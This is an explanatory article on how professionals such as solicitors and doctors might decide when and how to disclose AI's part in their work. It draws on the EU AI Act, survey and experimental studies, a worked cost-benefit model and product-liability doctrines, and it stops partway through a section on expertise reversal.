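# How Much to Tell People About AI's Part in Professional Work: Matching the Disclosure to the Recipient and the Stakes

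## What telling people about AI use is meant to achieve

AI disclosure means telling the person who receives a piece of work that artificial intelligence (AI) had a part in it and what that part was. Doctors, lawyers, financial advisers and journalists now use AI tools for much of what they hand to other people, and they have to decide whom to tell, what to say and how prominently to say it. Some rules treat every case the same, others depend on the work, and a few people would make disclosure depend on the reader too.

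Suppose a landlord's solicitor uses an AI model to turn a forty-page lease into a two-page summary, and sends it to two parties who are about to sign, the legal department of a company that rents flats for its staff and a first-time tenant. Both copies end with the sentence "AI was used in preparing this summary." The company's lawyers have the lease open beside the summary and know which clauses cause trouble, so they would probably notice within minutes if the summary left out the break clause, which governs leaving early. The tenant may well read only the summary, and would then discover the omission when trying to move out. Whether the solicitor should give both the same disclosure depends on what the disclosure is meant to achieve.

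### Notice, consent and marks that only software reads

Notice means telling the recipient. Consent also requires the recipient to agree before the work goes ahead. The tenant who reads the line at the foot of the summary has had notice. To get consent, the solicitor would have had to ask before giving the lease to the AI model, and to offer another way to get a summary if the tenant refused.

A machine-readable mark serves neither purpose, because nobody can detect it without special tools. *When Should You Disclose AI Use?*, Taylor Dykes's guide for the web and software design consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, gives the example of the statistical watermark that the AI company Anthropic released for its newer Claude models. People can't see it, and screen readers can't detect it.

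Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, puts the two duties on different parties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain the division. Providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, must mark synthetic output in a form that software can detect. Deployers, the organisations that use those systems, must tell people about deep fakes and about AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The company behind the solicitor's AI tool would therefore normally have to mark the lease summary, but Article 50 does not require anyone to tell the legal department or the tenant that AI was used, because a private summary is not published to inform the public. None of the article's obligations requires consent.

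### Four purposes, and the words each one needs

The solicitor might tell people about the AI to let them decide whether to accept the work, to prompt a check, to avoid a false impression of who did the work, or to establish who is responsible for it.

To decide whether to accept the summary, the tenant needs to know what the AI did and what else is on offer. "An AI model wrote this summary; before you sign, our solicitor can go through the lease with you instead" would be enough. The usual legal test of what a professional must disclose is materiality, meaning whether a fact is likely to matter to the recipient's decision. Timing matters as much as wording. Article 50 requires disclosure no later than a person's first encounter with the AI system or its output, and by that standard a line at the end of the document comes late.

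A disclosure meant to prompt checking has to tell people what to check. Its aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI-assisted work when it is right and questioning it when it is wrong. "AI was used" gives the tenant nothing to do, whereas "AI summaries sometimes leave out conditions, so compare the paragraph on leaving early with clause 14" gives them a two-minute check. It is doubtful whether people do anything useful with a bare label. *Process-Oriented Evaluation* followed people as they edited scientific abstracts written by humans or AI, with and without a label naming the source.

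*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that when editors with a master's degree or more knew an abstract was AI-written, they restructured it less (a drop of 16.1%) and substituted more phrases (a rise of 18.8%). Editors with less education treated AI-written and human-written abstracts much alike. Knowing the source therefore changed how the better-educated editors worked, but it did not obviously make them check the text more carefully.

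A disclosure avoids a false impression by describing what people did and what AI did. A tenant who gets a summary on a solicitor's letterhead will assume that a solicitor wrote it. In an example from Dykes, the American television station KXAN explained under an article that its journalists gathered the facts, AI helped convert the article into its current format, and staff edited and approved the result. Readers seem to care about this sort of detail. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 people in the United States a short description of someone writing with AI, from either the reader's or the writer's side, and asked whether disclosure was necessary. More people said yes when the writer could not have produced the text alone, and when the writer used the AI's words with little change. The writer's effort made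 no detectable difference.

To establish who is responsible, a disclosure has to name a person, or at least a role, and state what that person checked. It may not need to mention AI. "A solicitor has compared this summary with the lease, and the firm answers for its accuracy" would work just as well for a summary written without AI. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) surveyed 109 computer scientists, 71% of whom expected a notice to include a statement of responsibility. They also examined 13,867 notices in papers for two conferences and found such a statement in 2% at one and 23% at the other. The respondents were volunteers who probably already had views on the subject, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by sampling.

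Prompting people to check the work can also conflict with establishing responsibility. A warning to verify everything, given alone, shifts the burden of an error towards the tenant, who is least able to bear it.

*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) gives a worked example of how much a disclosure's purpose changes its wording. A writer records the AI's part once, as a row of coded scores, and software turns the record into three statements: an explanation, a declaration for publishers and an entry for auditors. Only the auditors' version mentions that a human had partly reviewed the text, which is the fact a reader would most want when deciding whether to check it.

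### How much the AI did

"AI was used" can describe anything from a corrected comma to an answer that nobody read. Several groups have tried to divide up that range. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes six levels, modeled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Level 0 is work without AI, level 1 covers spelling correction and similar automation, and level 2 is brainstorming. At level 3 the work contains some AI-generated material that does not alter its meaning, at level 4 the AI contributes as much as a human co-author would, and level 5 is work produced entirely by an AI model.

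The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, hosts a rival effort. In a message to a W3C mailing list, Weekly (2026), a technologist, proposed a label in a web page's code with four values: none, ai-assisted, ai-generated and autonomous. Because the label attaches to part of a page, a news site could mark a reporter's investigation as "none" and the summary beside it as "ai-generated". Search Engine Journal's *Why Proposal To Label Sections Of AI Generated Content Is Controvesial* lists a further value, "mixed", for whole pages that combine them. W3C's *AI Content Disclosure Community Group* took up the work in February 2026. Its draft categories range from text written entirely by humans, through AI-assisted text and AI-written text that a human has reviewed, to text created automatically with no human oversight. W3C hosts the group but does not endorse it.

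*AI Content Disclosure Header* (Abaris, 2026) has a similar set of values for a signal that a web server would send with a page. Abaris intends it to accompany notices that people can read, and warns that anyone can fake it and that its absence proves nothing. The three scales give different results for the lease summary.

| The AI's part in the summary | Goumiri and colleagues | Weekly | Abaris |
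|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the solicitor's spelling | Level 1 | ai-assisted | ai-modified |
| Suggested an outline; the solicitor wrote every sentence | Level 2 | no clear match | ai-modified |
| Wrote the whole draft; the solicitor checked it against the lease and corrected it | Level 5 | ai-generated | ai-originated |
| Wrote the summary; nobody read it before it went out | Level 5 | autonomous | machine-generated |

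Goumiri and colleagues rate a document copied whole from an AI model at level 5 however much it is edited afterward, so a checked summary and an unread one get the same rating. That suits a reader who wants to know where the words came from. The other two scales are more useful to the tenant because they separate the cases by human review. Human review means that a competent person checks the substance of the AI output, not just its punctuation, before it reaches the recipient.

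The boundaries between these labels are still unclear. At a meeting of W3C's *Web & AI Interest Group* (2026), a co-chair asked what to call a memo that an AI model writes from a person's rough bullet points. Weekly agreed that the line between "assisted" and "generated" was probably the fuzziest part of his proposal. Another participant asked about material taken straight from a database or sensor, and Weekly thought "autonomous" would fit because no human had reviewed it. Someone objected that this was no longer an AI disclosure. The objection is fair, and it suggests that many readers care more about whether a person reviewed the material than whether AI produced it.

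A bare statement that AI was used tells people even less when use is routine. Weekly told the same meeting that he expected all web content to be at least partly AI-assisted within a few years, and Goumiri and colleagues cite an industry estimate that up to 74% of new web pages already contain some AI-generated material. Information theory gives a rough measure of the loss. If a share *p* of documents truthfully carries a label, seeing the label conveys −log₂ *p* bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The label conveys one bit at *p* = 0.5, 0.43 at 0.74, and only 0.07 at 0.95. A truthful "no AI" label becomes more informative over the same range, conveying 4.3 bits at 95% use.

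Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 96.5% of the AI-use notices in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, mentioned editing the text, which their survey respondents thought was rarely worth disclosing. Only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data, which the respondents rated the most necessary to disclose. One notice appeared word for word in 95 submissions. The European Commission lists spelling and grammar correction as an example of "standard editing", which needs no mark.

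### One notice for all, or a notice to fit

A blanket disclosure rule gives every recipient the same notice whenever AI had a part in the work. Mohapatra and Pruthi report that AAAI and IEEE, two professional societies in computing and engineering, ask authors to disclose any use of generative AI but give little further guidance. The best short argument for such a rule is that it doesn't leave the decision to disclose with the person who has a reason to keep quiet.

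Fang and colleagues found that when the writer let the AI take the lead, people who took the writer's perspective had 79.7% lower odds of calling disclosure necessary than people who took the reader's. When the writer steered the AI closely, the two groups' odds were about the same, because two of the statistical model's coefficients (−1.593 and +1.547, in log-odds) almost cancel. Writers and readers therefore disagree most in the cases where readers most want to know, which weakens the case for letting writers decide whether to disclose. However, the participants were judging imaginary situations, and none of them had a professional duty to the reader.

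Calibrated disclosure varies the presence, detail and prominence of the notice with the stakes and the recipient. The argument for it is that no single sentence can serve four purposes for two such different readers, and that people stop reading a notice they see on everything. Some experiments, though not all, also find a disclosure penalty, a fall in trust or rated quality when people learn that AI had a part in otherwise unchanged work.

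Some approaches fall between the two positions. Layered disclosure gives everyone a short notice and keeps more detail for those who ask or click. Mohapatra and Pruthi would make disclosure mandatory, recommended or optional depending on the research task, regardless of the reader. A publisher can list the tasks in each category in advance. Adjusting disclosure to the recipient is more contentious, because a solicitor has to judge a particular person and may misjudge them.

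The stakes depend on how much the recipient loses if the work is wrong and how hard that loss is to undo. A company might lose more money on a bad lease than the tenant would, but the company can absorb the loss, while the tenant may have nowhere else to live. Fang and colleagues found no significant difference between texts meant for evaluating the writer, for learning and for entertainment. That result doesn't count against varying notices by stakes, because they varied the purpose of the text, not how much the reader stood to lose.

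Recipient sophistication is what the recipient knows and can check. It has two parts, subject knowledge (of medicine, law, finance or the news topic) and AI knowledge (of how AI tools fail), and a person can have one without the other. The company's lawyers would recognise a bad break clause but might not expect a fluent AI summary to leave out a break clause. The tenant could be a software engineer who knows how language models go wrong but has never read a lease.

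## Judging whether the AI's part matters enough to mention

Before the solicitor chooses any words for the two copies of the lease summary, there is the question of whether the AI's part is worth mentioning at all. A rough calculation helps. Suppose that the notice would be specific, such as advice to compare the paragraph on leaving early with clause 14, and that the solicitor has already checked the AI's draft. The notice then pays when

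*p·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*r·V*

The left side is the average loss the notice prevents. Here *p* is the chance that a serious error survives human review, *d* is the chance that a recipient who has read the warning catches it, and *L* is the loss if nobody does. The right side is the average loss the notice causes. Every recipient spends *c* on checking, whether or not there is an error to find. When the summary is sound, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, there is a chance *r* that the notice leads the recipient to reject it. *V* is the loss from that rejection, perhaps a second solicitor's fee and a delay.

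As an illustration, suppose a thousand tenants receive the notice, with *p* = 0.02, *d* = 0.6, *L* = £50,000, *c* = £30, *r* = 0.05 and *V* = £2,000. Twenty of them get a summary with a serious error, and twelve of those catch it, which saves £600,000. All thousand spend £30 each on checking, £30,000 in total. Of the 980 with a sound summary, 49 reject it, at a cost of £98,000. The notice therefore saves £600 per tenant and costs £128.

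| Illustrative case (*c* = £30 and *r* = 0.05 throughout) | Loss prevented | Cost of the notice | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant's lease, as above | £600 | £128 | Yes |
| Little at stake: *L* = £500, *V* = £20 | £6 | £31 | No |
| Better review: *p* = 0.002 | £60 | £130 | No |
| The tenant can rarely find the error: *d* = 0.05 | £50 | £128 | No |

When little is at stake, the check alone costs five times what it saves. Better review, which cuts *p* from 0.02 to 0.002, reduces expected loss by £900 per tenant, while the warning in the first row saves £472 after its costs. A firm that can afford only one of the two should usually spend the money on review.

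In the last row a warning fails, but each tenant still faces the same expected loss of £1,000 as in the first row. These tenants need help with checking, perhaps a phone call in which the solicitor reads clause 14 with them, since staying silent would not help them. If the help brings *d* back up to 0.6, notice and help together are worthwhile as long as the check costs less than £502.

*d* is also low for the company's lawyers, but for the opposite reason. They would probably have found the missing break clause without the warning, and only catches that result from the warning should count.

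Few firms know their own *p*, but they need only know whether it is above or below a threshold. With the other numbers from the first row, that threshold is about 0.0043, or one serious error in roughly 230 checked summaries. A firm that audited a sample of about 700 summaries and found no serious errors could be 95% confident that its rate was below the threshold.

The value of *r* depends heavily on the audience. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), professional programmers reviewed code with and without a note that AI had assisted the human author, and the note produced no detectable penalty. Of these reviewers, 97.8% used AI to generate code themselves. An earlier experiment by Gai and colleagues found a penalty among the code reviewers overall, of whom only 41% had adopted AI, but none among the adopters.

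Patients react differently. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which 1,276 adults rated a doctor. Their willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 points when AI wasn't mentioned, 3.32 when the doctor used it for administration, 3.16 for diagnosis and 3.15 for treatment. The three AI groups did not differ significantly on any rating. Mentioning administrative AI therefore made people less willing to see the doctor without giving them anything useful to check, which counts against notices for trivial uses. A drop in a rating doesn't translate directly into a rejection rate, but the tenant's notice would stop being worthwhile only if *r* rose above about 0.29.

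A general warning can also raise *r* without raising *d* much. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment with 500 people, explaining the risks of AI models lowered people's trust in them, especially when the risks concerned health, but didn't make people more confident about when to rely on them. This evidence is indirect, because being confident is not the same as catching errors, but it suggests that the calculation works better for notices that tell people what to check than for ones that only tell them to be careful.

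### Reasons to tell people even when nobody will check

The calculation treats a notice only as a way to catch errors, but people want notice for other reasons too. Of 2,021 American adults in *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 62.7% said it was very true that notification mattered to them, and 4.8% said it did not matter at all. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, 89.2% of patients thought medical centres should tell patients about their use of approved AI tools. Hardly any of these patients could check a scan, so *d* was close to zero for nearly all of them.

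Respect is one reason to mention AI's part. A man interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* wanted his doctor to mention AI so that he would know it had influenced the doctor's opinion. Another patient in the study said he didn't ask plumbers about their tools either. The solicitor can't know in advance which view the tenant holds.

Consent also matters, because the tenant might object to the solicitor giving an AI model a document that contains their salary and current address, even if the summary is perfect. Honesty matters too. If the tenant asks whether the solicitor wrote the summary, the truthful answer does not depend on *p*, *d* or *L*. A family doctor quoted in *Physician Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Therapeutic Relationship* saw no reason to hide the tool from patients and would tell them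 what it was for.

It seems better to treat consent and honesty as limits on the calculation than to assign them values and add those to the left side. Adding them would permit a lie whenever the values were low enough. The formula also omits a practical risk of silence. People who discover undisclosed AI use later may lose more trust than if they had been told at the start, according to the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*.

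Respecting people does not require telling them about every use of AI. Heart patients in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* wanted to know about AI in surgery, diagnosis and monitoring, but some were content not to hear about its use in scheduling appointments. In *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real-time artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, participants thought the amount of information should be in proportion to the consequences. Some regarded the AI as one more piece of equipment and worried that hearing about it would only raise questions during the examination.

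The professional who sets *p* and *r* has reasons to put *p* too low and *r* too high. Fang and colleagues found that writers think disclosure is less necessary than readers do. A firm can limit the problem by having someone other than the author set the values for each type of document rather than case by case.

### The sliding scale in medical ethics

Medical ethics has an older version of the idea that professionals should demand more when more is at stake. It concerns decision-making capacity, also called competence, the ability to understand and weigh a medical choice. Someone else decides for patients who lack it.

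In 1985 the ethicist James Drane proposed a sliding scale with three levels for judging a patient's competence. *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (Culver and Gert, 1990) describes the scale before arguing against it. If a treatment is safe and clearly beneficial, the patient need only be aware of the situation and agree. If the diagnosis is doubtful, the treatment is somewhat dangerous or there are real alternatives, the patient must understand the risks and outcomes of each option. If the patient's decision is life-threatening and looks irrational, the patient must give reasons that connect the medical facts to their own values. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended a similar view in *Deciding for Others* (1989), accepting that a patient could be competent to consent to a low-risk, life-saving procedure but not competent to refuse it.

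Culver and Gert reply that competence belongs to the person and should not change with the danger. They describe a depressed doctor who refuses treatment for a disabling illness and understands the options as well as his own doctors do. On Drane's scale he is competent. Then the illness becomes life-threatening. His understanding and reasons have not changed, but he now counts as incompetent unless he can give reasons of the kind the scale requires.

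Culver and Gert imagine two doctors who agree about everything a patient says and does but disagree about how dangerous the symptoms are, and so reach opposite conclusions about the patient's competence. Culver and Gert would keep the standard for competence the same whatever the risk, and admit that doctors may sometimes override a competent patient's refusal. They would allow this only when the refusal would lead to death or serious permanent injury and benefit nobody.

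Scholars still disagree about whether the standard for judging a patient competent should rise with risk. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 works. Of these, 22 supported a standard that rises with risk, 12 would keep the standard fixed but ask for stronger evidence that the patient meets it when the risk is high, and seven supported neither position. The disagreement depends largely on how competence is defined. All nine works that treat competence purely as a matter of the patient's abilities reject the rising standard, while 16 of the 17 that also count outside circumstances accept it. No critic in the review attacked the version that asks only for stronger evidence.

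Psychiatrists do use sliding scales. One interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases* described a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing. Another assessor had judged her unable to decide what to eat. After a speech therapist found that certain foods carried less risk of choking than staff had thought, the psychiatrist judged that she could decide.

Most objections to the sliding scale do not apply to disclosure. A finding of incompetence stops someone from making their own decision, whereas a fuller notice only takes up a little of their time. The solicitor can tell the tenant more about a £50,000 lease than about a £500 one without judging the tenant's competence.

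The objection does return if the solicitor treats the stakes as evidence about the reader, for instance by assuming that the tenant must not understand the lease because it is expensive. The rent doesn't affect what the tenant understands about leases. The proposal to ask for stronger evidence when the stakes are higher avoids this mistake, and it is probably the most useful part of the debate for disclosure. For a £500 agreement, the solicitor might reasonably assume that a reader with a legal job title will check the summary. For a £50,000 lease, it is worth asking whether the reader has the lease and intends to read it.

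Drane's top level has no counterpart in disclosure, because it depends on what the patient decides, and a notice has to arrive before the decision. The problem of two doctors who disagree applies equally to disclosure. Two solicitors in one firm may differ about how dangerous a clause is, so the same tenant would get a warning from one and nothing from the other. This is a real drawback of calibrated disclosure, and the firm can reduce it, though not remove it, by agreeing in advance which kinds of document count as high-stakes.

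### Experiments that vary the stakes

The evidence is mixed on whether recipients pay more attention to the AI's part when they have more to lose. If they did, that would suit an approach that bases disclosure on the stakes.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for a blood clot and asked them to imagine being the patient. The technician consulted a reference book, asked an AI system to check the scan, or worked while an AI system monitored everything automatically. In half of the versions, the technician made two mistakes and corrected them. The AI was always right, and the scan always succeeded. The researchers then combined the participants' ratings with those of 157 people from an earlier experiment with the same structure, but about academic advice.

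| Perceived expertise, on a seven-point scale | Academic adviser | Ultrasound technician |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.87 | 4.61 |
| Expert asks the AI for a check | 5.67 | 4.99 |
| AI monitors automatically | 5.73 | 5.71 |

Automatic monitoring raised the technician's rating by 1.11 points over working without AI, while the way AI entered the work made no significant difference to the adviser's rating. Mistakes lowered people's opinion of the expert in both settings, with no sign that the drop was larger in medicine. Kim and colleagues rightly warn against attributing the difference in ratings to the higher stakes in medicine, because the settings differed in other ways. One used a short video and the other an interactive session, and people may expect different things of technicians and advisers. The experiment shows that learning AI was involved can raise people's opinion of an expert, so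 *r* can be zero even among patients.

Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, tested the effect of the stakes more directly. They randomly gave 2,675 American adults a story about either possible leukaemia, described as potentially fatal, or possible sleep apnoea, described as a problem of comfort and lifestyle. Each person then chose between a specialist doctor and a clinic where an AI system made the diagnosis. Overall, 47.1% chose the AI clinic, and the disease made no significant difference to the choice.

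By contrast, patients' average acceptance of AI in *Use and Control of Artificial Intelligence in Patients Across the Medical Workflow* fell from 3.77 for mild diseases to 3.29 for moderate ones and 2.97 for severe ones. But each of the roughly 210 patients rated all three levels, and people who see all three can tell that the question is about severity. A real patient has one disease, so the Robertson result is the better guide to what patients would do.

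Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) found a similar pattern for personal-finance advice in *Trustworthy FinAInce*. They wrote eight scenarios that varied the stakes, the uncertainty and how easily someone could verify the advice, then gave 285 American adults four pieces of advice each. Each piece was written in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner or an online community, and its source label was correct, missing or wrong. The scenario mostly affected how risky and unsafe the advice seemed. Scenario, style and label together explained only 9.8% to 14.8% of the variation in perceived quality, trust and willingness to follow the advice.

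Higher stakes do not seem to make people more cautious with AI advice either. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people could decline to answer questions they were unsure about. AI advice made them less willing to decline, even when the advice was wrong and correct answers earned a reward. Raising the stakes did not significantly change the advice's effect on willingness to decline or on accuracy, but it did reduce the effect on confidence by 10.5 points.

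In the calculation, *L* can rise a great deal while *d* stays the same. The solicitor should not assume that the tenant will read the summary more critically just because the lease is expensive. For the tenant to check clause 14, someone has to point it out.

### When the tool is more accurate than the professional

In many tasks, AI now makes fewer mistakes than a professional working alone, so a notice about its use can harm people by driving them away from it.

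Suppose, again for illustration, that solicitors working without AI leave a serious error in 6% of lease summaries, compared with 2% with AI and human review. A tenant who rejects a sound AI-assisted summary and gets an unaided one instead takes on a 6% chance of losing £50,000, or £3,000 on average. Adding the £2,000 in fees and delay raises *V* to £5,000 and the cost of the notice from £128 to £275. The notice is still worth giving because it prevents a loss of £600, but it would no longer be if *r* rose above about 0.12.

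The better response is to include the AI's accuracy in the notice. When Robertson and colleagues added a sentence saying that studies had proved the AI system more accurate than specialists, the odds of choosing it rose by a factor of 1.48, enough to turn an even split into roughly 60 to 40. *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care* (Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 3,030 people in Germany about imaginary hospital AI systems. Accuracy mattered most to them, explaining up to 10.5% of the variation in their answers, more than transparency, cost or the system's independence from doctors. They expected AI to do better than current standards, not just match them.

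Some patients care about more than accuracy. Robertson and colleagues also interviewed 24 patients in Arizona in 2020, and most said they would see only the oncologist even though the AI laboratory in the story was more accurate. Nearly all would rely heavily on their own doctor to decide whether to use AI, and most still wanted to know about it. Attitudes may have changed since then, but a professional should respect a patient's choice of a less accurate human, provided the patient knew about the difference in accuracy.

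By the same reasoning, the absence of AI can be worth mentioning. A bioinformatician in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* asked whether a doctor on night duty poses a greater risk by looking something up or by failing to. Patients are divided about AI in general. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a survey of more than 13,000 people, 48.5% were confident that AI would improve health care and 43.6% trusted it to give accurate information about their diagnosis. Support looks stronger when AI is shown to work. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, 71.2% of patients agreed that doctors should use it on medical images if it demonstrably improves care. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 48% of patients favoured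 using AI to check doctors' judgement and 20% opposed it. Many patients seem to want this kind of check, and some might choose another hospital if they learned that theirs did not use AI. For them, the absence of AI would be material in the usual legal sense.

It is worth telling recipients that AI was not used when they can act on that information. Suppose the solicitor tells tenants that nobody has run an AI check, and half of them then pay £30 for one. The error rates above imply that this would cost an average of £15 per tenant and save an average of £1,000. If the tool prevented only one serious error in every 2,000 summaries, each £30 check would save an average of £25, and there would be no point in mentioning that none had been run.

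A duty to mention unused AI tools could produce an endless list of things the professional did not do. Surgeons do not ask patients to approve each type of suture, as the same bioinformatician pointed out, and clients do not want a list of every program their solicitor didn't use. The duty would stay small if it applied only when good evidence shows that the tool does better on this particular task, the gap is large enough to affect what a sensible person would do, and the recipient could get the tool's help somewhere.

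A professional who finds that all three hold should normally just use the tool. The notice is for cases where something prevents that, such as a firm's ban on uploading clients' documents. The tenant can then run the check elsewhere before signing.

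## Judging what the recipient knows and can check

Advice to compare the summary with clause 14 helps only a tenant who can find and understand the clause. In the calculation, *d* was the chance that a recipient who has read the warning catches the error. That chance depends on what the recipient knows about the subject and about AI, and on whether they have the original document and time to read it.

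| Recipient | Subject knowledge | AI knowledge | Most useful thing to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist who helped test the hospital's AI tool | High | High | Which tool and version, and what nobody has checked |
| Senior doctor with an AI summary of a patient's notes | High | Low | Where this tool tends to go wrong |
| Programmer with an AI-assisted diagnosis | Low | High | Who checked it, and how to get a second opinion |
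| First-time tenant with the lease summary | Low | Low | One check to make, and someone to phone |

The senior doctor would notice a wrong dose at once, but a missing allergy is harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. Doctors learn to spot haste in a junior colleague's notes, but an AI summary usually reads just as smoothly when something is missing. A disclosure such as "This tool sometimes drops old allergies, so check the allergy list" gives the doctor a fact that medical training doesn't supply.

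The programmer has the opposite problem. He knows that a model can be confidently wrong, but he can't tell whether it is wrong this time. He needs to hear what a doctor checked, because a list of typical AI errors would only repeat what he knows and might lead him to reject a sound diagnosis.

A line naming the tool and its version may be enough for the radiologist. The tenant needs more help than that, but explaining how language models work won't help them find a break clause.

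Recipients who know the subject also need the means to check the work. If one of the company's lawyers reads the summary on a train without the lease, they can check no more of it than the tenant can.

### Users who ought to know the danger

American courts have spent decades deciding when a manufacturer may omit a warning because of what the recipient knows. Their rules apply to manufacturers, not to solicitors or doctors who use AI, but the problem is similar.

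Under the sophisticated user defence, a manufacturer need not warn people who know, or ought to know, of a danger. A leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008). William Johnson, a trained air-conditioning technician, was brazing pipes (a process similar to welding) on an American Standard unit. Heat can turn the refrigerant, R-22, into phosgene, a poisonous gas. Johnson said the gas had given him a lung disease, and he sued the company for failing to warn him.

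Johnson lost the case. The danger had been general knowledge in the trade since as early as 1931. He held the highest federal certificate for his work, which required him to understand what refrigerants turn into at high temperatures, and since 1997 he had received a safety sheet every time he bought R-22. The judges reasoned that a warning adds nothing for someone who already knows the danger, and that warning everyone about everything would invite "mass consumer disregard and ultimate contempt for the warning process".

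Johnson had read the sheet but said he hadn't understood that he should avoid heating R-22. This didn't help him, because the test is what the trade as a whole should know. The judges said a manufacturer could hardly find out which technicians had misread their manuals or forgotten their training.

The defence covers only the particular risk that caused the harm, so general competence is not enough. Some federal courts applying Michigan and New Jersey law accept it against claims that the manufacturer was careless, but not under strict liability, where the injured person need not prove carelessness. Those courts hold that manufacturers must warn every foreseeable user, sophisticated or not, which is close to the case for blanket disclosure. *Defining Sophistication*, a law-review article by Manning, also finds ambiguity in the California opinion and looks for a better standard.

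The argument against needless warnings applies well to AI-assisted work, since the company's lawyers do not need the solicitor to tell them that break clauses matter. The assumption that a profession already knows the danger is less reliable here. Johnson's certificate covered the hazard that he said had injured him, whereas a licence to practise law is no evidence that its holder expects an AI summary to leave things out. The typical errors of AI tools also change from one model to the next, while R-22 still breaks down as it did in 1931, so lawyers' experience with last year's tool may mislead them.

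The judges' practical reason for looking at the whole trade was that a manufacturer can't question every technician. That reason is also weaker for the solicitor, who has two recipients and can ask both, though it still applies to a newspaper with a million readers. Besides, the defence settles who pays for an injury, while a professional deciding what to disclose should be trying to prevent one.

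### Warning the person who advises the recipient

The learned intermediary doctrine lets a manufacturer warn an expert intermediary instead of the user. The Supreme Court of Texas explained the reasoning at length in *Centocor, Inc. v. Patricia Hamilton and Thomas Hamilton v. Michael G. Bullen* (2012). Patricia Hamilton took the drug Remicade for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, and developed a syndrome resembling lupus. All her doctors knew the drug carried this risk. The two who prescribed it testified that they had told her, and she testified that they had not. A jury put 85% of the blame on the manufacturer, Centocor, and the trial court awarded her and her husband about $4.8 million.

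The Supreme Court of Texas held that a drug manufacturer that adequately warns the prescribing doctor has no further duty to warn the patient. The court reasoned that prescription drugs are complex and affect people differently, and that patients can get them only through a doctor, who knows both the drug and the patient. It also thought it better for the patient to hear the warning from that doctor. At the time of the ruling, the highest courts of at least 35 states had accepted some form of this rule, and only West Virginia's had rejected it outright.

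The Texas judges relied on their own earlier decision about an exploding bottle cap, which allows a warning to be left to a go-between only if the go-between is adequately trained and warned, knows the product's dangers and can pass the warning on. In a later case, about flint for abrasive blasting, they listed six factors for deciding whether a supplier must also warn its customers' workers: how dangerous the product is, its purpose, the form of any warnings, the reliability of the go-between, the size of the risk, and the burden of warning everyone directly.

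Courts have also made exceptions. Some require a direct warning in mass vaccinations, where no doctor makes an individual judgement about the patient. A minority require one for oral contraceptives, and New Jersey's highest court has done so for drugs that companies advertise directly to patients.

California has also limited the doctrine. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a patient sued a maker of electroconvulsive therapy devices, and her doctor testified that he would have prescribed the treatment even with a stronger warning. The lawyer Boranian explains that the manufacturer's duty is still to warn the doctor. However, the patient can win by showing that the doctor would have passed on the stronger warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have declined the treatment. Bloomberg Law's *Medical Device Warning Suits Get California Top Court Clarity* (2024) quotes Justice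 Groban, who wrote that the ruling takes account of the "essential role of the physician's recommendation". Wisner Baum, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, stresses that the ruling also keeps a part for the patient in choosing the treatment.

In AI-assisted work, the doctrine fits the company that sells the tool. The company can give the solicitor detailed information about the tool's errors and leave the solicitor to explain what matters to the tenant. The doctrine doesn't excuse the solicitor, who as the intermediary has to pass the warning on. In the Hamilton case, every doctor knew of the risk, but the patient still said that nobody had told her.

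If the tenant had a lawyer, the solicitor could rely on that lawyer as an intermediary. To apply the conditions from the bottle-cap case, the solicitor would check that the lawyer knows AI wrote the summary, has the lease, and will advise the tenant before the tenant signs. If any of these conditions fails, the solicitor should tell the tenant directly. Telling both the lawyer and the tenant is usually safer, and it takes only one more sentence, whereas a supplier of bulk flint may have no way to reach its customers' workers. The sentence takes up some of the tenant's attention, but not much for one tenant and one lease.

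The flint case is also relevant to the company's copy of the summary. The company's lawyers can check the summary, but its staff will live in the flats and may read only a copy. If so, the solicitor's notice should be written for them as well.

### When extra guidance gets in the way

Research on teaching offers some support for giving experts shorter notices. The psychologist Slava Kalyuga and colleagues described the expertise reversal effect, in which guidance that helps novices stops helping people who know more, and can even hinder them. The usual explanation is that working memory holds only a few new things at once. Guidance saves novices from having to work out what matters, but experts already know that and have to use working memory to match the guidance to their knowledge.

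*Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* summarises several experiments in which readers who knew little about a subject understood a fuller text better, while knowledgeable readers understood a leaner one better. In another study, adding a long explanation to an equation did not help advanced students, who could already read the equation.

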